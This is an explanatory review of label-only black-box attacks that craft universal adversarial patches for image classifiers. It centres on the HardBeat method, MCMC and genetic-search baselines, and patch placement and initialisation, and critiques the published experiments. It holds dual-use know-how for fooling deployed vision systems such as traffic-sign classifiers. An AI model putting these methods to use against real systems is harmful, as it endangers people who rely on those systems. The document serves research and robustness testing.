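# Label-Only Black-Box Search for Universal Adversarial Patches: Random Walks, Genetic Search and Gradient Estimation

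## What a label-only patch attack tries to do

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Each pixel in the picture is stored as three numbers (red, green and blue). CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small photographs, uses ten labels, including "cat", "dog", "frog" and "bird". Its pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so each consists of 3,072 numbers. The classifier, now nearly always a neural network, uses these numbers to compute a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score as its prediction.

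An attacker who can alter an image can try to change the label a classifier gives it. The best-known method is to add faint noise, which shifts nearly every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. For example, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, changed each pixel by at most 15 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial patch is instead a small, visible block of pixels that the attacker pastes over part of the image. The pixels inside the block can take any colour, while those outside it stay unchanged. People can see the patch, but many classifiers run with nobody checking each input, and Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, pointed out that someone who notices a patch may take it for a piece of art.

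Brown and colleagues printed such a patch as a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a widely used network, had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the sticker in view it chose "toaster" with 99%. This patch was targeted, meaning that the attackers had picked "toaster" beforehand. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. For example, the patch in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) changed the label that OpenAI's CLIP model gave to pictures from "person" to "zebra", "giraffe", "elephant" or "frisbee". The toaster patch was also universal, meaning that it worked on scenes that had not been used to make it.

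Both properties came from the training. Brown and colleagues pasted the current patch into random pictures at a random place, size and angle, computed how the probability of "toaster" depended on each pixel of the patch, and changed the pixels to raise it. A patch that suited only one background could not do well. They believed, but did not test directly, that the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture holding several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. A plain photograph of a toaster, pasted in the same way, did much worse.

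Computing how a probability depends on each pixel requires access to the network's internals. To attack a network without that access, Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four other networks and relied on its effect carrying over. Some of the newest work still assumes full access. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the gradients of ten models that link infrared pictures with text, and made a new patch for every image. Its grey patches covered about 5% of the image and reached a chosen target in 86% to 100% of cases.

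### What the attacker can see

The attack's difficulty depends on what the model returns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker may know nothing about the model and can only send inputs and read outputs. A query consists of sending one image and receiving one answer. Black-box attacks differ further in whether the answer contains scores or only a label.

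| Access | Other names | What the attacker gets | What a slight change to the patch reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | White-box | The whole model | For every number in the patch, which way to move it and how much it matters |
| Scores | Score-based, soft-label | Confidence in the labels | Whether the target label gained or lost ground, even when the prediction stays the same |
| Labels | Decision-based, hard-label | The predicted label | Usually nothing; a different label if the change happened to tip the prediction |

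Suppose a picture of a dog scores 0.90 for "dog" and 0.10 for "bird", and the attacker wants the model to label it "bird". A patch of 7 by 7 pixels has 147 adjustable numbers. An attacker with access to gradients can run one calculation backwards through the network to find how the "bird" score changes with each number. An attacker who sees only scores can change a number slightly, see the "bird" score rise from 0.10 to 0.11, and keep the change. Enough of these trials give a rough estimate of the gradient. An attacker who sees only labels gets "dog" both before and after the same change, and so can't tell whether it helped.

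*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) orders black-box attacks by how detailed the model's feedback is, including a middle case in which the model returns scores for only its top few labels. The paper improves on the best attack for that case, but the improved version still does worse than attacks that use labels alone. Published attacks that receive more detailed feedback therefore do not necessarily benefit from it.

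Label-only access matters because it is what many outsiders have. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that deployed systems rarely give out scores. They also argued that label-only attacks are useful for judging defences, because some defences merely hide the gradients or make the scores noisy, and an attack that reads only labels is more likely to get past them. A tester who owns the model can use its gradients to measure the worst case, which is NIST's main reason for studying white-box attacks. A label-only test instead measures how far a stranger with an ordinary account would get.

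In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues (2023) presented HardBeat, a label-only attack that uses a universal patch (they call it a "trigger"). They knew of no earlier attack that combined the two, though label-only attacks with noise already existed.

### The objective, and why labels flatten it

Write x for an image, p for the pixels of the patch, and m for the mask, a grid the size of the image that holds 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. Then (1 − m)·x + m·p, worked out pixel by pixel, is the patched image. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the patch's pixel replaces it. With f for the classifier and t for the target label, the attacker looks for

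the m and p that maximise the share of images x for which f((1 − m)·x + m·p) = t.

That share is the attack success rate (ASR). Brown and colleagues maximised a closely related quantity, the average log-probability of the target label. Raising one tends to raise the other, but almost any change to the patch shifts the probability slightly, while the label often stays the same.

No one can evaluate the share over all possible pictures either, so the attacker has to estimate it from a sample. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (Hogan and Kailkhura, 2018) made this point about universal noise. In HardBeat's main setting, the sample is 100 attack images, which the attacker uses to develop the patch.

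Suppose that one of the images is the dog that should become a bird, and that "dog" and "bird" are the only possible labels. As the patch changes, the score for "bird" may rise from 0.10 to 0.49 while the label stays "dog". The label changes to "bird" just past 0.50. The space of possible patches therefore has a boundary between those that give "dog" and those that give "bird", and the attacker learns from the label only which side a patch is on. A hundred attack images give a hundred such boundaries in the same space, and the measured ASR is the percentage of images for which the patch is on the "bird" side. The ASR can take only 101 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%, while a 7 by 7 patch in a fixed place has 256 to the power of 147 possible colourings, or about 10 to the power of 354.

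Vast numbers of patches therefore share each value. Plotted over the space of patches, ASR forms a surface of flat steps, with zero slope on each step and a jump at each edge. A patch can get much better while its ASR stays the same. For example, a change might raise the score for "bird" from 0.20 to 0.45 on all hundred images and leave the ASR at 0%, even though another small change could flip dozens of them. The attacker also sees which images flipped, and a good method can exploit that, but each image's label has the same limitation because it stays constant until it flips.

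Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) showed in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that, for a small three-layer network, the attacker's loss (a measure of how far the attack is from success) is continuous when computed from scores but has only discrete levels when computed from labels. They judged it almost impossible to optimise the discrete loss directly for inputs with many dimensions, so they searched instead for the direction with the shortest distance to a change of label, because that distance usually varies smoothly. This method suits attacks that add faint noise, where the aim is to keep the distance short, but a patch attack doesn't limit how much the pixels inside the patch can change.

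The steps also complicate the idea of a local optimum. On an ordinary hilly surface, a local optimum is a summit where every small move leads down, but which is not the highest summit. On a stepped surface, it is a whole flat step surrounded by lower steps, with a higher step further away. Small moves from the middle of this step don't change the height, but the same is true on a step halfway up a long slope, so small moves can't distinguish the two.

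According to Tao and colleagues, a small random change to the patch hardly ever alters a prediction. A larger change might, but it can also skip past the best region. They illustrate the problem with a surface of loss instead of success, so the local optima appear as minima. Their drawings are two-dimensional sketches of a 147-dimensional surface whose real shape they did not measure. We know from arithmetic that the surface is flat between jumps, but the number of local optima and the distances between them are guesses that only the search's performance can support.

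### HardBeat's threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In most of their experiments, Tao and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of 50,000 queries and 100 images of a source class, the class whose images the patch should make the model mislabel. Testing one patch on all 100 images takes 100 queries, so the budget allows at most 500 such tests. For GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images in which some classes have fewer than 100 test images, they used 50 images and 25,000 queries instead. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights or training data, and sees only the top label for each query, without scores or a ranking of the other labels.

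The patch measures 7 by 7 pixels on a 32 by 32 picture, so it covers only 4.79% of the pixels (49 of 1,024) but spans more than a fifth of the width. Tao and colleagues wanted to stay below 5% so that the patch would neither hide the picture nor attract attention, and 7 by 7 is the largest square under that limit (8 by 8 would cover 6.25%). The attacker pastes the patch in digitally, always at the same place, whereas Brown and colleagues trained theirs to work at different places, sizes and angles. A HardBeat result is therefore weak evidence of how a printed sticker would perform in front of a camera.

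Tao and colleagues formally count an attack as successful if its attack success rate (ASR) is above 1/C, where C is the number of classes. This condition is lenient, since any ASR above 10% meets it on CIFAR-10. Readers therefore need the ASR itself to judge a claim that such an attack "succeeded".

### Two meanings of "universal"

Brown and colleagues used "universal" for a patch that works in any scene. Tao and colleagues likewise describe their goal as a patch that works on any input, both in their paper and in their conference slides, but what they built and measured is narrower. HardBeat makes one patch for each pair of source and target classes, and the reported ASR is the share of source-class test images that the patch moves to the target class. A frog-to-bird patch has to work on new images of frogs, but not on images of trucks. In the program that Tao and colleagues released, the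 user likewise enters a pair such as "1-2" and receives a patch that makes the model classify class 1 images as class 2. There are 90 such pairs with ten classes, and 1,806 with the 43 classes of GTSRB.

Benz and colleagues faced the same naming problem with noise made for one source class and one target. They conceded that it "does not strictly fall into the group of universal attacks", because it does not attack all classes, but kept the word "universal" because a single pattern is applied to every image. They also found that noise fitted to one source class tended to move images from other classes to the target as well, unless they trained it not to. HardBeat's patches may have the same effect on other classes, but the published success rates cover only the source class.

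The best patch for one source class does at least as well on that class as any all-scene patch of the same size in the same place, so the class-pair attack is easier. An ASR of 90% for one pair therefore doesn't estimate how often a single patch would succeed on pictures from many classes. It is still a real weakness, because someone who puts a sticker on a "turn right" sign knows what the sign shows and needs a patch only for that class.

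### The steps in outline

HardBeat first sets the patch's location and initial appearance. It then repeats steps 3 to 6 below until the queries run out.

1. Place: the attacker tries random positions with random colours and fixes the position that gave the highest ASR.
2. Start: with the position fixed, random changes to the colours that raise the ASR stay, and the rest go.
3. Pick a point: the next round begins from the current patch, from one of the best earlier patches, or from a blend of two earlier ones.
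4. Estimate a direction: the attacker adds many small random changes to the chosen patch, pastes each version on the attack images, and combines the changes according to the labels that come back.
5. Update: the patch's pixels move in the combined direction.
6. Measure: the attacker records the new patch with its ASR, which makes it available for a later step 3.

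## Choosing a search method: random walks and genetic search

HardBeat borrows from two older search methods. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) walks at random from one patch to a similar one, while genetic search keeps a pool of patches and combines them. Both can run without gradients or scores because they need only a measure of how good a patch is, such as the ASR on the attack images. Tao and colleagues built HardBeat because they judged that either method alone would use up the query budget too quickly.

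### A random walk that favours better patches

MCMC dates from the early 1950s, when physicists at Los Alamos simulated a liquid in equilibrium with its gas. According to Geyer's *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, their main insight was that they could use any random process that visited each arrangement of the molecules as often, in the long run, as the real liquid would, without reproducing the molecules' real motion. MCMC is therefore a way to draw samples from a probability distribution. An attacker wants to find one very good point instead, and this difference causes some problems later.

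For a patch in a fixed place, each point is one colouring of the patch. Suppose the attacker wants a walk that visits every patch in proportion to its ASR, so that a patch with an ASR of 0.60 gets twice as many visits as one with 0.30. One step from the current patch p goes as follows:

1. Propose: the attacker adds a little random noise to each of the patch's 147 numbers, which gives a candidate p′.
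2. Measure: the attacker finds the ASR of p′ on the attack images.
3. Decide: the walk moves to p′ with the probability a below, and otherwise stays at p for another step.

a = min(1, [ASR(p′) · q(p | p′)] / [ASR(p) · q(p′ | p)])

Here q(p′ | p) is the probability density of proposing p′ when the walk is at p. If the noise is as likely to lead from p to p′ as from p′ back to p, the proposal is symmetric and the two q terms cancel. What remains is the Metropolis rule:

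a = min(1, ASR(p′) / ASR(p))

Suppose the current patch flips 30 of 100 attack images and the candidate flips 24. The ratio is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8, so the attacker draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if the number is below 0.8. A candidate that flipped 36 images would have a ratio of 1.2, so the attacker would be certain to accept it. Either way, the step takes 100 queries, because the attacker already knows the current patch's ASR and only has to test the candidate.

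Unlike a search that accepts only improvements, a walk that sometimes accepts a worse patch can leave a local optimum. But the rule accepts worse patches too often for an attacker who wants the best one. If patches with an ASR near 0.1 outnumber those near 0.9 by a million to one, a walk that follows the rule exactly spends only about nine steps in a million near 0.9. The attacker can make the walk favor better patches more strongly by using a power of the ASR. With the tenth power, the walk accepts the drop from 0.30 to 0.24 with a probability of about 0.11 instead of 0.8, but it also gets stuck more easily.

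The size of the noise matters just as much. Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, ran the rule for 10,000 steps on a one-dimensional curve with several peaks. With noise of up to 1 in either direction, the walk accepted about half of its proposals and reproduced the whole curve. With noise of up to 0.1, it accepted more than 90% but explored only one peak. A high acceptance rate can thus mean that the steps are too small. Robert gives about one in four as the usual target acceptance rate for a plain random walk, but warns that the theory behind this figure assumes an idealised bell-shaped distribution.

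### No memory, and a slow start

A sequence of random points is a Markov chain if the probabilities for the next point depend only on the current point. The procedure above fits this definition, since it adds noise to p and the ratio compares p′ only with p. An attacker can record the best patch so far and use it at the end, but this record doesn't affect where the walk goes next. If the walk drifts from an ASR of 0.30 to 0.24 and then to 0.20, it can return to the first patch only by chance. When the walk rejects a candidate, it makes no further use of the 100 labels the attacker obtained for that candidate.

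Statisticians accept this limit because it helps guarantee that the walk visits points in the right proportions. Robert explains that a walk continually tuned on its own past output is no longer a Markov chain, and that the usual remedy is to let the tuning fade away. An attacker who wants one good patch doesn't need this guarantee and so loses little by using the past, as HardBeat does by design.

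The other complaint about MCMC is that it starts slowly. Early points depend heavily on where the walk began, so users often discard them, a practice called burn-in. In one of Geyer's examples, a chain that began ten standard deviations from the centre of its distribution needed several hundred steps to reach the region where it should have been. Tao and colleagues think burn-in takes too many steps to be practical for a patch attack, especially in a space with many dimensions.

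That objection is only partly right. Burn-in protects averages from a bad starting point, but an attacker doesn't compute averages, so a good patch from step 5 is as useful as one from step 500. Geyer says even statisticians don't need burn-in, because they can start from a point they already know to be reasonable. The objection is right that the walk needs enough steps to get from a poor patch to a good one, and the budget allows only 500 candidates. Geyer's minimum for serious work is an overnight run, which in simpler problems means millions or billions of steps.

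Short runs also mislead. Geyer describes walks that seem to have settled but have explored only one part of the space, because reaching the next part takes longer than the whole run. The model may therefore have a worse weakness elsewhere even if the ASR levels off over the last hundred steps.

### The first patch searches used scores

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, applied the Metropolis rule to changes that should not affect a picture's label, such as a shift, a distortion or an object in the way. To map the changes that a classifier handles badly, they made the walk visit each change in proportion to 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label, multiplied by a factor that made extreme changes less likely.

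The method needs confidence scores. Ignoring the second factor, suppose a small black box lowers the confidence in the correct label from 0.90 to 0.70. The doubt rises from 0.10 to 0.30, a ratio of 3, so the walk accepts the box even though the label has not changed.

In the experiment closest to a patch attack, Fawzi and Frossard covered parts of face photographs with three black rectangles and tested VGG-Face, a face recognition network. Four numbers define each rectangle, so the walk searched only 12 dimensions. After 1,000 steps per run, they found fairly small rectangles that made the network misidentify the person, often by covering the nose. They showed examples but gave no success rate for these rectangles. Each walk used a single photograph and accepted any wrong name, so the rectangles were neither universal nor targeted.

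Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) measured success rates for Fawzi and Frossard's method in *PatchAttack*, where they credit it as the first black-box patch attack. They used it as a baseline, called Hastings Patch Attack (HPA), with three grey rectangles on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. In the untargeted test, HPA reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a common network, from 72.8% to 0.4%, though the rectangles covered 18% of the picture on average. HPA used all 10,000 queries on every picture because it drew 10,000 samples and kept the best.

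HPA did poorly in the targeted test. With 50,000 queries per picture, it reached the chosen label on 23.2% of pictures and covered 71.5% of the area. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the plain rectangles, which can hide what is in the picture but add nothing that looks like the target. They then ran the same sampler with better material and compared it with their own method, which trains a small network by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to place the patches.

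| Targeted attack on ResNet50 | Pictures that reached the target | Area covered | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis sampling, grey rectangles (HPA) | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| Metropolis sampling, rectangles of any one colour | 24.8% | 69.6% | 50,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, rectangles of any one colour | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Metropolis sampling, textured squares | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |
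| Reinforcement learning, textured squares | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |

With textures, the random walk succeeded as often as reinforcement learning but needed 66% more queries. What the attack searched over affected success far more than the search method did. But the attack relied on 30 textures per label, which Yang and colleagues prepared in advance using ImageNet's training pictures and a separate network, and it could paste up to ten squares on one picture. All these attacks also used the model's scores and treated each picture separately, so the 99.8% success rate doesn't show what a label-only walk could achieve with one patch for a whole class.

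### What happens when only labels come back

With labels instead of scores, the quantity in the Metropolis rule for a single image is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Fawzi and Frossard mention this all-or-nothing classifier as a special case of their framework, but the rule's ratio is undefined whenever the current patch fails. Suppose the current patch leaves a dog labelled "dog". The ratio is 0/0 if the candidate patch also fails and 1/0 if it succeeds, even though the walk should clearly accept the candidate in the second case. Geyer states the general condition that the walk must start at a point where the quantity is above zero.

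When the walk starts at a successful point, the rule works, but crudely. It accepts any candidate that also succeeds, since the ratio is 1/1, and rejects any that fails, since the ratio is 0/1. The walk therefore moves randomly within the region of success, because the rule does not rank the points there.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced for label-only attacks with noise, adds a preference of its own. It starts from a picture that the model already labels as the attacker wishes, which may be random noise in an untargeted attack or a real picture of the target class in a targeted one. The attack then moves this picture towards the original while the model keeps giving the wrong label. Each step has two parts:

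1. The attacker adds random noise that leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and queries the model.
2. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the picture slightly closer to the original and queries again. If the label becomes correct, the picture goes back to where it was.

The attack shrinks the random part when far fewer than half of the noisy pictures keep the wrong label, and enlarges it when half or more do. Strictly speaking, this adjustment already uses a little history.

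The walk is simple and works with almost any definition of success, but it is slow. On ResNet-50, it used an average of about 1.2 million queries per picture across 20 pictures before it stopped improving. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. An attacker who accepts a less perfect result needs far fewer queries. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the model still classified the picture as a Dalmatian, though people could plainly see a tiger cat. Ten runs on another picture ended at two different solutions of similar quality, so the outcome can depend on chance.

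The Boundary Attack doesn't carry over directly to universal patches. It must start from an input that the classifier already assigns to the target class. When the attack can replace the whole image, a real picture of that class is enough. A patch attacker would instead need a 7 by 7 pixel patch that already makes the classifier label a hundred different frog images as "bird", and they don't have one. The Boundary Attack also works by reducing the distance between the adversarial image and the original, and a patch attack has no such distance to reduce.

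Averaging over many images fixes most of the problem with the Metropolis rule. With 100 attack images, the ASR can be 0.03 for one patch and 0.02 for the next, and the ratio of 0.67 is a usable acceptance probability. The walk now needs only a patch that flips a single image, rather than one that works on all of them. However, each ratio requires a hundred queries instead of one.

If both patches have an ASR of zero, the ratio is still 0/0. The attacker can keep trying random patches until one succeeds on at least one image, or add a small constant such as 0.01 to every ASR. With the constant, two patches at zero have a ratio of 1, so the walk accepts every move between them and has no guidance until a patch succeeds. For some class pairs, this may never happen within the budget. Tao and colleagues examined the pairs on which HardBeat's ASR stayed near zero and found that none of its random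 changes had produced the target label.

### Following the gradient

A plain random walk proposes moves in every direction alike, and in 147 dimensions most of them are useless. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) tilts the proposals uphill. Write π(p) for the quantity that sets how often the walk should visit p. *Issues in designing hybrid algorithms* (2011), an account of how to combine such samplers, gives the MALA proposal in a form equivalent to this:

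p′ = p + (h/2) · ∇log π(p) + √h · z

The gradient ∇log π(p) points in the direction where log π rises fastest. The number h sets the step size, and z is fresh random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Without the middle term, this is the plain random walk.

The proposal is no longer symmetric, because a move uphill is more likely than the same move in reverse. The two q terms therefore don't cancel, and the walk has to use the longer formula for a. *Log-concave sampling* (2018) bounds the number of steps needed to reach a tolerated error δ, with and without the acceptance test, for smooth distributions with a single peak. The bound grows with the logarithm of 1/δ for MALA, which uses the test, and with 1/δ² for the same proposals without it. By these bounds, cutting the error to a tenth takes the uncorrected walk a hundred times as many steps but adds only a fixed number to MALA's.

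Using the gradient also helps. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithms for Bayesian Posterior Sampling* (2022), the time to reach the right distribution grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d for the plain walk, but only to the cube root of d for MALA, which uses the gradient. For a patch with 147 numbers, d is 147 and its cube root is about 5.3. These are growth rates, not step counts, and they hold for a class of statistical problems far better behaved than the ASR of a patch, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

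Tao and colleagues nevertheless describe existing label-only attacks as similar in essence to MALA. Such an attack estimates a direction from random changes to the current point, as HardBeat does, and uses it in place of the gradient. It then moves and repeats the process from the new point. They use this comparison to attribute two known weaknesses of MCMC to these attacks, the slow start and the lack of memory.

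The likeness to MALA is loose because, in their own description of existing attacks, the patch moves in the estimated direction with no counterpart to MALA's acceptance formula. The procedure is closer to hill climbing with a noisy estimate of the direction, so MCMC theory doesn't guarantee that these attacks work or prove that they must be slow. Regardless of that theory, an attack that starts afresh from its latest patch makes no use of earlier good patches. Brendel and colleagues had already suggested that the Boundary Attack might improve if its proposals took account of which recent ones had succeeded.

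### Genetic search

Genetic search has the memory that a random walk lacks. Its vocabulary comes from biology, but the steps are plain:

1. Pool: the attacker creates a set of random patches and measures the ASR of each.
2. Selection: patches with a higher ASR are more likely to become parents.
3. Crossover: two parents yield a new patch, for example with the left half of one and the right half of the other, or with each pixel from a parent chosen at random.
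4. Mutation: the attacker changes a few pixels of the new patch at random.
5. Replacement: the attacker measures the new patches, keeps the best of old and new, and returns to selection.

Genetic search can keep a patch that flips 30 images in the pool until a better one replaces it, so a bad step doesn't lose it. It also avoids the 0/0 problem if selection depends only on which of two patches has the higher ASR. But flat steps are still a problem, because selection is random when all patches in the pool have the same ASR.

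Crossover is also risky. Joining the left half of one patch to the right half of another works if each half helps on its own, but if the network reacts to a pattern that spans both halves, cutting the patch destroys that pattern.

Genetic search uses most of its queries to measure offspring. With a pool of 20 patches and 100 attack images, measuring the first pool takes 2,000 queries, and so does measuring each later generation of 20 new patches. A limit of 50,000 queries therefore covers the first pool and 24 generations. If 15 of the 20 offspring in a generation are worse than everything already in the pool, the attacker has used 1,500 queries on patches that are discarded. Tao and colleagues say genetic search does poorly because each generation uses many queries and many of the new patches are not good enough to keep.

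The complaint that genetic search wastes queries on discarded offspring was published without a count of them, and it applies to random walks too. A walk that accepts one proposal in four, the rate Robert recommends as a rule of thumb, also uses three quarters of its queries on patches it rejects. The better argument against genetic search is that crossover and mutation don't use the labels to work out which way the pixels should move, whereas a direction estimate does. Evolutionary search is still viable for label-only attacks, and one such method, SparseEvo, is among HardBeat's main competitors.

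### The two methods on their own

Tao and colleagues compared HardBeat with a pure MCMC attack and a pure genetic attack, using the same patch size and query budget for all three. They attacked two ResNet18 models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from Google Street View. Each dataset has 90 class pairs. The table gives the number of pairs for which each method found a patch with an ASR above the threshold.

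| Dataset | Method | Above 90% | Above 80% | Above 50% | Above 30% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MCMC | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Genetic search | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | HardBeat | 7 | 11 | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| SVHN | MCMC | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| SVHN | Genetic search | 0 | 1 | 7 | 18 | 43 |
| SVHN | HardBeat | 4 | 9 | 34 | 57 | 74 |

HardBeat passed 50% on about six times as many CIFAR-10 pairs as either baseline, and on about five times as many SVHN pairs. Neither baseline found a patch above 90%. The two baselines performed similarly. Genetic search got above 10% on more pairs, which might mean that a varied pool finds a partly effective patch more often, but it was no better at turning such a patch into a strong one. Differences of one or two pairs are not meaningful, since the paper gives one count per method and no spread over repeated runs.

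The size of HardBeat's lead is harder to interpret, because the paper barely specifies the MCMC and genetic search baselines. Its appendix describes the other competitors, but for these two it refers back to the introduction and the section on intuition, which explain the methods only in general terms. The paper cites a general textbook for each and omits the noise size, the pool size, the crossover and mutation rates, and whether the baselines started from the same patch as HardBeat. It is also unclear whether the MCMC attack used a direction estimate, as MALA would, or plain random noise.

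Even the baseline's acceptance rule is uncertain. The introduction describes a method that accepts a candidate with some probability if it is better and discards it otherwise, whereas the Metropolis rule always accepts a better candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one. If the baseline followed the introduction exactly, it could never escape a local optimum by accepting a worse candidate, and it would also reject some improvements.

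These omissions matter because, as Robert's example shows, the size of the noise alone can decide whether a walk explores the whole space or stays at one peak. Poor settings might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a better-documented competitor, did only slightly better. HSJA is a label-only attack that uses a direction estimate, and Tao and colleagues adapted it to patches. It passed 50% on 7 CIFAR-10 pairs and 9 SVHN pairs.

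Tao and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a good attack needs both a directed search and a memory of past patches. The table doesn't establish this, because HardBeat also weights the attack images in a way that neither baseline does, which could give it a lead even without memory. A tester who wants to know how much combining the two adds should give all three methods the same starting patch and budget, try several noise and pool sizes for the baselines, and publish the settings with the results.

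## Placing the patch and choosing its starting pattern

HardBeat's main search works best when it starts from a patch that already gets at least a few attack images classified as the target class. Tao and colleagues look for such a patch in two stages (their Algorithm 2). The first stage finds a position for the patch, and the second improves its pattern, meaning the colours inside it.

Stage one repeats three steps:

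1. The attacker picks a position at random. Once 70% of the repetitions are over, they pick only positions within two pixels of the best one so far, in each direction.
2. They fill the patch with new random colours.
3. They paste it on all the attack images, measure the ASR, and record the position and pattern if the ASR is the highest yet.

Stage two fixes the best position for the rest of the attack and adds random noise to the pattern, keeping only the changes that raise the ASR.

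Each repetition in either stage takes 100 queries, so 50 repetitions of each stage would use a fifth of the budget. Tao and colleagues' paper doesn't give the number of repetitions or the size of the noise in stage two. Anyone repeating the experiment should record both, because queries used here are not available for the main search.

### Counting the positions

An s by s patch has 32 − s + 1 possible positions along each side of a 32 by 32 image, so a 4 by 4 patch has 29 × 29 = 841 positions in total. Tao and colleagues give 784 (28 × 28), which omits the last position in each direction. Their pseudocode samples from the correct range, so the error doesn't affect the attack. The 7 by 7 patch in their main experiments has 26 × 26 = 676 positions.

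Testing one pattern at every position would take 67,600 queries, more than the whole budget. It would also be unreliable, because a good position could score badly if its random pattern had bad colours. Testing ten patterns per position would reduce that problem but take 676,000 queries, so stage one has to sample positions. With 100 repetitions, for example, the first 70 would cover about a tenth of the positions. The other 30 would test positions in the 5 by 5 square around the best one found so far, and the square would move whenever a better position was found.

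### Do neighbouring positions behave alike?

The local search makes sense only if good positions lie close together. Tao and colleagues say they observed this, and attribute it to the continuity of deep learning models, which means that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output.

But moving a random pattern by even one pixel changes it a lot, because neighbouring pixels have unrelated colours. With HardBeat's starting patterns, each colour value where the old and new positions overlap changes by about half of the full range on average. A better reason is that the attacked models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so they tend to react similarly when a pattern moves slightly.

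The procedure also doesn't match the observation that one pattern works at many nearby positions, because the pseudocode draws a new pattern at every repetition, even during the local search. It therefore relies on a weaker link, that a position where one random pattern did well is also good for others. Shifting the best pattern would use the observation directly. Tao and colleagues propose something similar for a sticker with a fixed design, where stage one would search only for the position, but they leave the experiment to future work.

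Independent evidence supports the idea that a patch's position affects how well it works. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches on ImageNet pictures over a dense grid of positions and found "hot-spots" where the patches did the most damage. They also compared ways of choosing a position for a patch covering about 5% of the picture. ResNet-50 gave a wrong label in 39% of cases when the position was random, 32% when it was the best of four preset offsets from the centre, and 46% when a separate segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to objects, placed the patch over the object.

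For 84% of the pictures, at least one position produced a wrong label. A poor position can therefore make an attack fail, but a better one is unlikely to help HardBeat as much as these results suggest. The best position differed from picture to picture, whereas HardBeat must use one position for a whole class, and Kimhi and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. Their segmentation method is still worth trying because it needs no queries to the attacked model. An attacker could average the object maps of the attack images and begin stage one where the objects usually are.

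### What is lost by never moving the patch again

Fixing the patch's position cuts the number of candidates by a factor of only 676, leaving some 10 to the power of 354 colourings, although Tao and colleagues say it substantially reduces the search space. The practical benefit is that the search then changes only colours, which can shift gradually in an estimated direction, while a position can only jump from pixel to pixel. A fixed position also makes earlier patches easy to blend later, because they all cover the same pixels.

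Stage one judges a position by how well random colours work there. But a position where random colours flip three images may not be the one where a finished patch would flip the most, and HardBeat cannot correct the choice.

Other attacks keep moving the patch. The attack in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) alternates between changing the pattern and moving the patch a step up, down, left or right. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tries either a new position or a new pattern at each step and searches for positions in a window that shrinks over time. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to choose both together. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026)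 uses scores to choose the position again at every iteration.

HardBeat could use the simplest of these ideas with a modest number of extra queries. Testing the current patch one pixel away in each of four directions takes 400 queries, so ten such checks during an attack would use 8% of the budget.

For universal patches, Croce and colleagues used a random position in each training image instead of searching for the best one. They trained on 30 images at a time, and changed the images and positions every 10,000 queries. This is a harder task, but the resulting patch doesn't depend on one exact position. A tester concerned about printed stickers should prefer this approach, or at least measure how much HardBeat's ASR falls when the finished patch moves by a pixel or two.

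### Why the starting colours are extreme

The obvious way to draw a random colour is to pick each of its three numbers evenly between 0 and 1. HardBeat instead picks each number evenly between −4 and 4, then clips it: anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 1 becomes 1. The range is 8 units wide, so the results are easy to work out:

- Half of the numbers (4/8) become 0.
- 37.5% (3/8) become 1.
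- Only 12.5% (1/8) stay in between.

About 74 of the 147 numbers in a 7 by 7 patch are therefore 0, 55 are 1 and 18 lie between. Two thirds of the pixels get one of the eight purest colours, such as black, white, red or yellow. The patterns are somewhat dark because the range is centred on 0 rather than 0.5. Tao and colleagues give no reason for this choice. A range from −3.5 to 4.5 would make 0 and 1 equally common.

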